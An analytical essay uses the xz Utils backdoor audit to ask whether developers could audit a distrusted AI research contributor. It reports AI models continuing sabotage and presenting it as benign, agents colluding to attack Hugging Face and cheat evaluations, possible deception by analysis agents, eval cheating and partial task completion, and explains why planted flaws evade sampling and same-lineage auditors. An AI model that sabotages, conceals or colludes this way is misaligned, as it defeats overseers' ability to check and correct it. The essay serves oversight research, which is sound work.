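# Where the xz Utils analogy breaks down for auditing AI research contributors

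## What happened at xz Utils and how the work was audited

A retrospective audit is a review of everything an author has contributed to a project, done after the project has stopped trusting that author. One took place in the spring of 2024, after xz Utils, a compression package widely used on Linux, was found to contain a backdoor planted by one of its two maintainers. The other maintainer, Lasse Collin, removed his colleague's access, reviewed more than a year of the colleague's changes, kept most of them and published his notes.

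The case matters to AI safety because AI models now do some of the work of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. An AI contributor is a model whose code, experiments or arguments enter that research, whether it runs as one copy or as many. If its developers lost confidence in it after a year, an obvious plan would be to follow Collin's example by cutting off the contributor, reviewing its work and keeping what is sound. How far that plan would carry over depends on what Collin had to work with, so the details of his review matter.

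### From the first patch to the backdoor

Collin designed the .xz file format with others between 2005 and 2008. It compresses files to about 70 per cent of the size they would be in the older gzip format, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), and other programs use it through a library, liblzma. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two large Linux distributions, use xz Utils. Collin nevertheless maintained xz Utils alone, as an unpaid hobby.

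An account named "Jia Tan" sent its first patch to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021. That patch and the ones that followed were harmless. Through the spring of 2022 other accounts, probably invented for the purpose, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share the work. By the end of June he was describing Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already". On 30 December Tan merged a batch of commits, or recorded changes, directly into the repository, which holds the project's files and their history. Each commit names an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who entered it. The two can differ, and *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Hess, 2024) notes that Collin entered many of the commits Tan wrote.

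During 2023 Tan took over most of the upkeep. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, classified the account's contributions line by line and found more documentation and translation than code. Tan also answered users' questions, maintained the automated tests and announced releases. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, counted 24 proposed changes that Tan merged without anyone else's review. Such merges don't by themselves show bad intent, since the same search found 43 by a legitimate new maintainer of another project, whom the previous maintainer had met and vetted.

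The backdoor had two parts. On 23 February 2024 Tan merged binary files that looked like test inputs for the decompressor but contained the hostile code in obfuscated form. Tan kept the trigger out of the repository and put it in a build script inside the release tarball, the archive that distributions download and compile. The script was included in the tarballs for version 5.6.0 on 24 February and version 5.6.1 on 9 March. When a distribution built its package from the tarball, the script unpacked the code from the test files and linked it into liblzma. Several distributions patch their OpenSSH server, the program that accepts remote logins, in a way that loads liblzma. On those systems, the code would have let whoever held a particular private key run commands without logging in.

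Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, discovered the backdoor through its side effects; nobody had caught it by reading code. He was running small benchmarks when he noticed that failed SSH logins were using a lot of processor time (Alden, 2024). In his message disclosing the backdoor on 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a refused login took about 0.3 seconds without the backdoored library and 0.8 seconds with it. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He first thought Debian's own package had been compromised, then traced the problem to the xz project.

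By then, the hostile test files had been in a public repository for five weeks. A reviewer would have had little evidence of the attack, since the files were opaque and nothing in the repository would have run the code inside them. *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, published within days by the Linux news site LWN, attributed the discovery to a great deal of luck and to free software developers' habit of looking into strange behaviour.

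### Collin's review

The first step was to remove Tan's access. GitHub, which hosted the repository, suspended both Tan's and Collin's accounts and restored Collin's on 2 April. On 30 March Collin stopped the project's mail from reaching Tan. He also deleted the subdomain that pointed to web pages Tan controlled. He recorded all this on a page of facts about the incident on Tukaani, the project's website. Tan had never had access to that site or to the repositories on Collin's own server, so Collin could keep working there while GitHub kept its copy locked until 9 April.

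His first repair, committed on 30 March, concerned Landlock. This Linux feature lets a program give up access it does not need, so an attacker who takes over the program gains less. The xz Utils build script checks whether the system supports Landlock by compiling a few lines of test code. Replying in Freund's thread, Velvindron (2024) traced the fault to a commit that Tan had written on 26 February and described as a fix. The commit had put a stray full stop at the start of a line, which stopped the test code from compiling, so the check always failed, even on systems that supported Landlock.

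The systematic review took longer. Collin posted a first, unfinished version of his review notes on Tukaani on 15 April and version 1.0 on 29 May. The notes run month by month from December 2022 to March 2024, in the order in which commits entered the repository. Przymus and Durieux describe a review of almost three years of commits, but the notes cover only sixteen months. Starting in December 2022 still makes sense, because Tan began to merge directly that month and earlier changes had gone through Collin.

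Each entry pairs a commit, or several related commits, with a verdict, and by far the most common verdict is "OK". Collin reduced the reading in several ways. The project maintains older release series in separate stable branches, which receive copies of selected changes from the master branch. Once he had established that the copies were good, he only had to read master. Where Tan had moved code around over many commits, as with the checksum routines for Intel and ARM processors, he judged only the final state. This is a fair shortcut for software because nobody runs the intermediate drafts. For commits that claimed only to reorder lines or change the style of quotation marks, he included short shell commands that cancel out whatever stayed the same, so that a reader can repeat the check in seconds.

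The verdicts other than "OK" show more of what the audit involved. Collin judged some code "OK enough" after cleaning it up himself, which in one case included fixing a memory leak in a test. He marked one change from April 2023 as broken and pointed to the later fix. He still thinks some additions to the library's programming interface are useless, and recalls that Tan kept insisting until he gave in. A refactoring from January 2023 had introduced a fault that did not surface until November, and the first attempt to fix it was also wrong. Reading one of Tan's tests led Collin to a bug in error reporting, which he fixed. He substantially rewrote code from July 2023 that scales memory use, after finding a needlessly complicated loop and a "less than" that should have been "less than or equal". As far as anyone can tell, none of this was sabotage, but Collin did not have to decide, because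 a repair works equally well whether the fault was accidental or malicious.

Collin's account of one large commit shows how much he knew that an outsider could not. Colomar (2024) had searched the history for commits with unusual time zones and singled out a rewrite of the decompressor from 12 February 2024, which added 532 lines, as especially suspicious. Collin explains that Tan wrote the change at his request, that the first version dated from April 2023, and that he edited the change and committed it himself. He also addresses the part that looks dangerous. The new code checks only once per pass through the loop that at least 21 bytes of input remain, although a routine that may read a byte can run up to 48 times in that pass. The routine cannot read a byte every time, and Collin reports that the limit has been verified both mathematically and by experiment. Comparable code had been in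 the Linux kernel since 2010.

The same kind of knowledge resolved other suspicions. Freund had remarked that no test used the new test files, but Collin explained that the test script picks up every file in the directory. LWN had interpreted a change to the project's security policy as an attempt to limit disclosure of flaws. Collin had already asked Tan to simplify some neighbouring templates, and he found the change reasonable. The commit is therefore not evidence of bad intent, though this does not prove that Tan's motive was innocent.

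The malicious work is concentrated in the last three months. The first commit that Collin identified as preparing the backdoor dates from January 2024. According to another entry from that month, a passing remark of his about dictionary size had given Tan an excuse to update part of the hidden code. The hostile test files and the Landlock sabotage followed in February, along with an instruction telling Git, the version control system, to ignore the build script that would carry the trigger. Collin judged that instruction correct in itself, because the file is one of several that the build tools generate. He also marked a group of March commits, with titles about fixing typos and updating tests, as belonging to the backdoor. He removed ifunc, a feature that lets a program choose between versions of a function at startup, because the backdoor had used it as its way in. After that removal, the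 commits under three earlier entries, two from June 2023 and one from November 2023, no longer mattered.

Collin checked translations separately from the commits. He compared the translation files with those of the volunteer project that supplies them and found only ordinary differences, such as spacing. He also regenerated the compiled versions, and they were identical. He then checked the release tarballs that Tan had made before the backdoored ones, versions 5.2.12 and 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Apart from generated files, they matched the repository. The PDF manuals carry timestamps and are hard to reproduce, so he could only check that they looked normal and had a normal file size. One tarball had the wrong ownership data on its files. Collin had noticed this before the release and asked about it, but Tan would not admit to what was probably a mistyped command.

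He never reviewed anything in the .github directory, which holds settings for GitHub's own services. He also left trivial commits, such as corrections to comments, off the published list.

Clean releases came out on 29 May, the same day as version 1.0 of the notes. Debian, which had gone back to version 5.4.5 on 28 March, took the clean 5.6.2 on 15 June. Purging the malicious files from the history would have required rewriting the master branch without eight commits. Przymus and Durieux also count eight commits confirmed as malicious. The project left the history as it was because the files do nothing without the trigger, and a purge would mainly have reduced antivirus alarms.

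Collin also promised an article on how the backdoor got into the releases and what others could learn from it. As of August 2026, he still described it as unfinished on his Tukaani page and gave no estimated date, so the review notes remain his fullest account.

### How many commits there were

Published counts of Tan's commits range from 449 to 690. Colomar found 690 by searching every branch, which counts a change again whenever someone copied it to a stable branch, and several titles appear twice in Colomar's listing. Defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor*, a worked example for a tool that screens contributors, found 449 among 2,676 commits on the repository's default branch, or 450 with a slightly different command. Nealon gives a share of 17.38 per cent, which would be about 496 of the 2,854 commits that Nealon lists for the main branch. The difference may come from which branches or which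 of Tan's addresses were counted. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports "over 500 patches", but across several projects.

The best figure for the size of the audit is about 450 commits, because it counts each change to xz Utils once and anyone can reproduce it. Some of those commits predate December 2022, so the notes don't cover them. Eight of the 450 were malicious, a little under 2 per cent.

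### What made the audit feasible

Four conditions held at xz Utils, and without any one of them Collin's two months of work would have looked very different.

He had a finite list of changes to review, because Git had recorded every change to the repository with a name and a date, and Tan could add no more after losing access. The list was short enough for one person to read, given the shortcuts. Tan had also contributed to other projects, including the archive library libarchive, but those had their own maintainers and histories.

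Collin was also a competent judge who had not written the work under review. He had designed the format, knew why most of the changes existed and could recall conversations that never reached the public record. His independence was limited, since Tan had deceived him for two years and he had committed some of the changes himself. Git lists Collin as the committer of the Landlock sabotage, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* suggests that he most likely missed the full stop. He did much better once he had a reason to look. A month later, knowing that Tan had deceived him, he repaired the damage within two days of the alarm.

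Apart from the supporting personas, there was only one account to cut off. Tan's access to the project consisted of a GitHub login, a share in a mail address and a subdomain, and Tan lost all of them within days. Attributing the work was nearly as simple, because Tan and Collin had each signed the tarballs they made, and Collin saw no sign that anyone had forged a committer's name.

Finally, he could test the behaviour of the artifacts he was dealing with. He could check whether code compiled, whether a translation file regenerated to the same bytes, and whether a tarball matched its repository. When an argument about input limits looked doubtful, he could back it up with an experiment. Even the backdoor, which stayed inactive under some debuggers, added half a second to each login, a delay Freund could measure without knowing what he was looking for.

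## Three views on whether that audit could be repeated for an AI

Developers who lost confidence in an AI contributor might have none of the four advantages Collin had. They could still argue that the same kind of audit would work. A critic could reply that it would fail, and a third person that it would work only for some kinds of research.

No single published text appears to make any of these arguments all the way from xz Utils to AI research, so the versions below combine premises from separate sources. Much of the case against the audit comes from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The view that the answer depends on the kind of work draws on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Neither discusses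 xz Utils. Both are about whether developers can rely on AI-generated alignment research in the first place, not what to do with it once trust is lost.

### The audit carries over

1. An auditor can judge a piece of work on its merits, whoever or whatever produced it.
2. Developers can keep a fuller record of an AI contributor's work than an open-source project keeps of a volunteer's.
3. AI models can do most of the reviewing, so the capacity to review can grow with the amount of work.
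4. Most of the contributor's work is probably sound.

Therefore, developers who stop trusting an AI contributor can do what Collin did.

Collin judged the work on its merits, so he could fix a bug without deciding whether Tan had planted it. Carlsmith calls this output-focused evaluation and contrasts it with process-focused evaluation, which looks at how the work came about. A reader can assess a string theory textbook by working through its claims or by asking who wrote and reviewed it, and most people do some of both. After a loss of trust, the author's reputation no longer counts in the work's favour, so the audit has to rest almost entirely on the work itself. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer whose checks catch an employee's innocent bugs but would miss bugs that the employee was trying to hide. Those checks are adequate if the employer has good reason to think the employee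 is honest. An auditor of a distrusted contributor has no such reason, and so needs checks that would also catch hidden bugs.

The record of an AI contributor's work could be better than the one Collin had. Git preserved Tan's changes but not the conversations behind them. Collin's notes on Tukaani mention a mistake from May 2023 that reached the master branch because his feedback in a chat came slightly too late. The day after Freund's disclosure, LWN reader helsleym (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, quoted Collin's earlier remark that Tan had helped "a lot off-list" and pointed out that this off-list help made Tan's activities harder to audit.

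Developers can record far more of what an AI contributor does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning traces, including the plans it rejected. *XScientist* (2026) describes a Git-like record-keeping system for automated research that keeps failed lines of work as well as successful ones. It also notes that an operator who controls both the data and the records can fabricate a consistent history. Such logs therefore support an audit only if the contributor can't alter them.

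The case for AI reviewers rests mostly on capacity. Developers can run ten times as many copies of a reviewing model, whereas Collin couldn't have read ten times as many commits in the same two months. But those copies might not find anything. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang et al., 2026) reports that human auditors with full logs mostly failed to tell sabotaged research from honest research, although the best AI auditors probably did better.

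Tan's record is encouraging about the soundness of the work, since about 2 per cent of the commits were malicious. There is reason to expect a similar record from a hostile AI, because a saboteur that wants to keep its position has to do mostly useful work. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether models would continue sabotage attempts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. These figures cover deliberate sabotage but not honest mistakes, which an audit would also have to find.

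This last premise supports the value of an audit more than its feasibility. If most of the work is good, developers lose a lot by discarding all of it. But rare flaws are harder to find, because even a fairly accurate auditor will raise more false alarms than true ones.

### The audit fails

1. An AI contributor produces more than people can read in the time they have, so AI auditors must do most of the reviewing.
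2. The available AI auditors share weights, training data or training methods with the author, so they tend to miss the flaws it missed.
3. The contributor ran as many copies and may have helped to train other models, so developers can't say exactly which work is suspect or which auditors are independent of it.
4. Some of the most important alignment research is conceptual, meaning that no experiment or formal proof can settle whether it is correct. If the auditors overlook a flaw there, no test will reveal it.
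5. Later research builds on earlier research, so one missed flaw can affect many results.

Therefore, an audit could approve nearly everything, leave serious flaws in place and give the developers no sign that it had failed.

Bowkis and colleagues supply the premises about volume, shared flaws, missing tests and the spread of errors. The premise about identity has to come from elsewhere, because their paper isn't about tracing a contributor's work or ending that contributor's access.

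They also set deliberate sabotage aside, so their argument covers more cases. For the audit to fail, it is enough that an AI contributor makes mistakes its reviewers are bad at noticing, even if it doesn't resemble Tan. Training may encourage such mistakes if it rewards whatever human judges approve. Deliberate concealment would make the problem worse.

### How the failures compound

Each problem on this list has a fairly obvious remedy on its own. The argument is strong because each problem tends to stop the remedy for another from working.

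If there is too much to read, developers can add AI auditors, but shared flaws limit how much each new auditor contributes. Suppose a contributor leaves 10,000 pieces of work, 200 of them flawed, and every auditor misses a fifth of the flaws. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, two of them together miss 200 × 0.2², or 8 flaws, and three miss between one and two. Now suppose that 20 of the 200 flaws are of a kind that every available auditor misses. Each auditor still misses a fifth of the total, but two together now miss about 22 flaws, and adding more cannot bring the number below 20. Developers who looked only at how often the auditors agreed would see little difference between the two cases.

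The remedy for a shared blind spot is a test that doesn't depend on anyone recognising the flaw. The slow logins Freund noticed served as such a test. There may be nothing comparable to measure when the flaw is a mistaken argument about what an experiment implies.

Developers could instead look for an auditor from outside the contributor's lineage, the group of models related by shared weights, shared training data or training on one another's outputs. They would need to know which models belong to that lineage. If the contributor wrote some of the data used to train a candidate auditor, that auditor may have inherited the contributor's flaws. Developers would also have to treat that training data as suspect, which adds to a record that was already too long.

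One investigation in 2026 faced the problems of both volume and shared models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how OpenAI agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. METR estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 in API credits, which pay for access to AI models. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators relied partly on analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The investigators acknowledged this as a limitation. They were studying the agents' conduct, not auditing research, but the amount of material had led them to use a reviewer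 that ran the same model as some of the agents it was reviewing.

The argument also has a weak point, because a flaw gets through the audit only if human readers, AI auditors and tests all miss it. Improving any one of these checks could be enough to catch the flaw, so developers can work on them separately.

To handle the volume of research, Bowkis and colleagues propose "compactification", in which an agent periodically writes a few new papers that capture the findings of a large body of work. A second agent tries to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, and the papers are scored on how well it does. People could then read the new papers instead of the originals. This is less useful for an audit, because the score rewards papers for reproducing the original conclusions even when those are wrong. Developers could also ask an agent to pick out the most important papers,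 but they would then have to trust its judgement.

**Shared flaws.** More varied auditors would help here. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* mentions having many different AIs check work when developers don't trust any one of them to do this well, and lists this among the expensive measures. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* makes a more speculative suggestion, which it admits might not work, to create a diverse population of simulated researchers who are likely to fail in slightly different ways and could notice one another's failures.

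**Missing identity.** Developers could label every output with the instance, or running copy, that produced it, which would restore something like Collin's list of commits. The *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever runs the system that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such records consistent across them. Developers would need equally good records of training data to find out which other models had learned from the contributor.

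In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge evaluates one step on which the rest of the case depends. A human may be able to judge that step without being able to judge the whole case. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can work when many pieces of evidence share the same hidden assumptions.

Of these repairs, independent auditors would help most, because they would make large volumes of work manageable and could also find mistakes in conceptual work. Better labelling would do little by itself, because developers would know exactly which work to check but still couldn't check it. But it would make the other repairs easier and, once someone had found a flaw, let developers trace what else depended on it.

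### It depends on the kind of work

1. A reliable audit needs some way of exposing flaws that doesn't rest on the auditor's opinion alone.
2. Code, benchmarked experiments and formal proofs provide one. Auditors can run the code, repeat the experiment and have a computer check the proof.
3. Conceptual research provides none at the time when the auditors have to judge it.
4. Auditors can separate conceptual research from the rest.

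Therefore, the audit can be repeated for code, benchmarked experiments and formal proofs, but not for conceptual research, which developers will have to handle in another way.

The division follows Carlsmith, who is fairly optimistic about evaluating empirical alignment research and much less so about research that people can assess only by thinking and arguing about it. His position is milder than the conclusion above. He expects empirical work to improve the methods for checking conceptual work, and he points out that some questions about deceptive AI began as theory and later became open to experiment. Auditors looking back a year later may therefore be able to test an argument that nobody could test when the contributor wrote it.

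Redwood Research similarly divides trust by task. Under its proposal, developers could defer fully to AIs on some tasks while keeping control over others, and it identifies conceptually loaded tasks as ones where people can't check the output effectively. An audit based on the same principle would restore trust in a distrusted contributor's work one category at a time.

Some recent AI research looks well suited to such an audit. Anthropic had automated researchers develop methods for reducing failures such as deception, and measured the results on safety benchmarks. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The leading method also stayed effective on a model 4.5 times larger and made the model safer in a separate multi-turn behavioural audit. If developers came to distrust the automated researchers, they could repeat all these measurements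 with other tools, without relying on the automated researchers' explanations.

Repeating the measurements would not let auditors confirm that the benchmark captures the kind of deception they care about. Bowkis and colleagues observe that tasks which look clear-cut are full of judgement calls, such as which behaviours to test for and how to interpret what a model did. A complete record doesn't solve this either. *XScientist* acknowledges that outside verification of a record can't repair an invalid study design. Proofs have a similar limit, since a computer can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that the assumptions describe a real AI system.

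The premise that auditors can separate the two kinds of work is therefore the most doubtful of the four. A single paper will often contain both, so auditors would have to sort individual claims. They might confirm that a method lowers a model's deception score and still be unable to say whether the model is safe to deploy. Answering that requires an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence to estimate how likely a model is to be safe. Carlsmith regards making such an assessment as at least partly conceptual work. If he is right, an audit could verify most of a contributor's work without reaching the judgement the developers wanted it for.

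## Whether an AI's output is too large to audit

Collin reviewed at most 450 commits between 30 March and 29 May 2024, or seven to eight a day. He was unpaid, and a full-time reviewer might go faster, but his pace gives a rough idea of how much one careful person can read. AI models now produce far more than that.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May. On 17 September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the 26 per cent figure, a newer measure that covers research as well as code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) explains that "leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the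 result. Anthropic also reported in September that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one internal platform.

All these figures come from Anthropic itself, and an auditor can't work out from a share of the code how many pieces of work there are to read. The number of agents is more useful for that. If each of the 30,000 made one change a day, a reviewer at Collin's pace would need about eleven years to read a single day's output. Outside the company, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* attributes 2.6 million public commits a week to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Few of those commits involve alignment research, and no single audit would have to cover them. But if a developer stopped trusting a model, even a tiny fraction of that output would be more than its staff could read.

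### How review changes as output grows

One software company's experience suggests what can happen to review when output rises quickly. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests (sets of changes submitted for inclusion in a project) they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. Because the developers took up AI at different times, the researchers could compare each person's monthly output before and after, using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months as a control.

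By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, an increase by a factor of 2.09. AI probably did not cause all of that increase; the researchers' main estimate of its effect, which excludes changes that affected the whole company in a given month, is a factor of 1.46. The raw figure matters more for an auditor, because someone has to read the extra work whatever caused it. The company's total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

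The number of human reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Human reviewers also commented less often, on about 39 per cent of pull requests before the change and about 21 per cent by the end. Approvals without a comment stayed at around half.

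The usual signs of trouble did not appear. The company merged 91 per cent of pull requests at the start of the period and 85 per cent at the end, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature.

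These results are decent evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but much weaker evidence that reviewers were still catching the problems they used to catch. A lenient reviewer merges more, so a steady merge rate can hide a decline in scrutiny. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem with it, so unnoticed flaws don't affect the revert rate. The xz Utils backdoor would have looked fine on both measures for five weeks. He et al. similarly note that these rates don't capture defects, incidents or maintenance problems in their own data, and that the growing number of pull requests dilutes the share of reverts.

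The decline in human review also makes a later audit harder. Collin could clear some suspicious changes because he remembered the reasons for them. At the company studied by He and colleagues, about a third of the pull requests had no human review by the end, and only a fifth had comments from reviewers. If the company later distrusted its AI tools, its engineers would remember little about why most of the changes were made.

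The company was unusually keen on AI, and the researchers treat their productivity estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Still, similar signs appear elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that most of the pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds of them came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line fell as output rose, and that the rate was far lower for automated accounts.

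Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to preserve human knowledge of the work before anyone needs it for an audit. Independent auditors would pick a contribution and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, the developer would have to hold back any release that depended on the contribution until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that makes continued development conditional on evidence of this kind.

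### What a random sample can find

An auditor who can't read everything can read a random sample. Whether that works depends on how many of the pieces are bad.

Suppose *k* pieces of work are bad and reviewers read a random fraction *f* of the total. The sample leaves out each bad piece with probability 1 − *f*, so it leaves out all of them with probability of about (1 − *f*)^*k*. xz Utils had eight malicious commits. With eight bad pieces, a 1 per cent sample leaves out all of them with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92 per cent. Reviewers would have to read a quarter of the total to have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one, and almost 99 per cent to have the same chance of including all eight.

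Suppose instead that 1 per cent of the work is flawed. A random sample of 300 pieces contains at least one flawed piece with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. That probability hardly depends on the total amount of work. The table applies the same sample of 300 to bodies of work of different sizes.

| Pieces of work in total | Chance that the sample includes one of eight bad pieces | Chance that it includes a flawed piece if 1 per cent are flawed |
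|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 22% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 2.4% | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 95% |

A large volume of output therefore makes a few planted flaws hard to find long before it makes general quality hard to check. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar calculation for their own audits. If a quarter of contributions would fail, nine random audits give a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure. If 5 per cent would fail, the same chance takes 45 audits. At low failure rates, they say, auditors need to rely on signs of risk to decide where to look. This helps only if the signs are reliable. At xz Utils, Colomar looked for unusual time zones, which led to the decompressor rewrite, but the rewrite was sound.

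Sampling can also reveal that work is flawed while leaving most of the flaws in place. If 1 per cent of a million pieces are flawed, there are 10,000 flawed pieces, and a sample of 300 would be expected to contain three of them. The developers would learn that they had a problem and roughly how large it was, but about 9,997 flawed pieces would remain undetected.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every flaw they read, but Shenoy and colleagues found that reviewers often miss flaws even in work they examine closely. If reviewers recognise only one flaw in five, the chance of finding a flaw in the sample of 300 falls from 95 to about 45 per cent. Reading about 1,500 pieces would restore the 95 per cent chance, which is tedious but possible. For the eight planted flaws, the same recognition rate cuts the chance of finding at least one from 90 to 34 per cent when reviewers read a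 quarter of everything. These calculations also treat misses as random, which is optimistic if someone has designed the flaws to escape notice.

### Which kind of flaw to expect

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published tests in April 2026 that bear on how likely deliberate sabotage is. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers the Claude models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Each acted as a research agent inside an AI company and carried out whole tasks without human help. The 297 scenarios varied in the purpose and method of the research and in whether it threatened the model's continued operation. AI graders looked for sabotage, and people reviewed what the graders flagged.

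None of the models sabotaged the research on its own initiative. The graders flagged some cases, but the reviewers attributed these to grading errors. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) also found no confirmed sabotage in an earlier round of tests on four frontier models.

A second test in the April study measured how often a model would continue sabotage that had already begun when it took over a task. Another model generated the first part of the task, including reasoning that showed an intent to sabotage. Opus 4.6 actively continued the sabotage in 3 per cent of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, about half of Mythos Preview's 7 per cent. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as benign in 65 per cent of cases while its reasoning showed otherwise, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for the two older models. An auditor who had only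 the finished work would have missed the clearest evidence in the cases where the reasoning contradicted the model's account of its work.

These results suggest that current models are unlikely to plant flaws in their work, but they don't rule it out. If each scenario were an independent draw from real research tasks, finding no sabotage in 297 of them would put the true rate below about 1 per cent, or 1,000 tasks in 100,000, with 95 per cent confidence. But the scenarios weren't drawn from real work. UK AISI found that all four models could reliably tell them apart from real deployment data when asked, so a model might behave better in the tests than elsewhere.

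There is stronger evidence for widespread, less sinister flaws. In the full paper on the April tests, Kirk, Souly and colleagues report that all the models sometimes only partly completed their tasks. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cybersecurity capabilities. A habit of cutting corners or cheating on tests would probably show up throughout a contributor's work, so checking a few hundred randomly chosen pieces would be enough to reveal it.

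An auditor should therefore expect poor work to be more common than planted flaws, unless the reason for the audit suggests otherwise. If developers stopped trusting a model because they caught it deliberately deceiving them, test results for models in general are a poor guide to what this one has done, and the auditor has to search seriously for a few hidden flaws.

Developers could also examine the model itself, an option Collin didn't have with Tan, and the effort this takes doesn't grow with the amount of work the model has produced. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of two benign models. A model that concealed its aims would presumably be harder to catch. Even if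 developers judged a model correctly, they would not know from that alone which pieces of its work to throw away, though they would know which kind of search to run.

### Starting without a known backdoor

Freund had already found the backdoor, so Collin could start there and work outwards to the commits that had prepared for it. For this part of the work, how much he had to read depended far more on what was connected to the backdoor than on how much Tan had written.

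Developers may lose trust in an AI contributor before anyone has found a fault in its work, because of a test result or something the model did in an unrelated task. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is an example of the latter. It gave OpenAI good reason to worry about the models involved but revealed no faults in anything else they had written, so an auditor of that other work would have had no backdoor to start from.

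The investigation of the attack is still the best available example of people reviewing AI activity on a large scale after the event. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the agents' 70,000 messages and files. They used $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript.

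In some ways their task was easier than a retrospective audit. They knew what had happened and wanted to know how. They had seven agreed questions, and almost all the material came from a single week. OpenAI could pick out most of the relevant transcripts by searching for contact with the message board.

They also used random sampling to check whether they had most of the relevant material, a question that sampling suits. They drew 100 messages at random, looked for the transcript that had produced each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

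The investigators could not read all of it. They handed most of the analysis to their GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large groups of other agents, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators tried to check it by hand, but the messages were hard to interpret without a lot of context, and the agents' reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. They had to defer substantially to agents they describe as "often-unreliable". Some of the agents' errors went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators expect that others remain. Misunderstandings could also last a while in so much material. Until their third visit, the investigators thought a recurring word on the board referred to a phase of a project, when it was an agent's name.

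Wijk and colleagues also list possible deception by the analysis agents among their limitations. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made its summaries too charitable. They also cannot rule out that Sol lied or deliberately misled them. Sol had taken part in the attack, and they worried that reading the transcripts could make it more likely to collude. They noticed no specific case of lying but are not confident that they would have detected one.

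The investigators also say that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would not have made most of these errors, but that the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. So AI reviewers solved the problem of reading speed. At $300 per transcript, reviewing one transcript from each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents would cost about $9 million, which a large AI company could afford. But the money would buy the kind of analysis the investigators received, most of which they could not check.

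### Reading only the load-bearing work

Developers may not need to read most of the work, because later results and decisions depend on only some of it. Even many mistakes in an abandoned experiment or an unused script would do little harm, so a saboteur has to put the flaw in work that later results or decisions depend on. If 2,000 pieces out of a million fit that description, nine people working at Collin's pace could read them all in a month, and the other 998,000 would no longer hide flaws planted in those 2,000.

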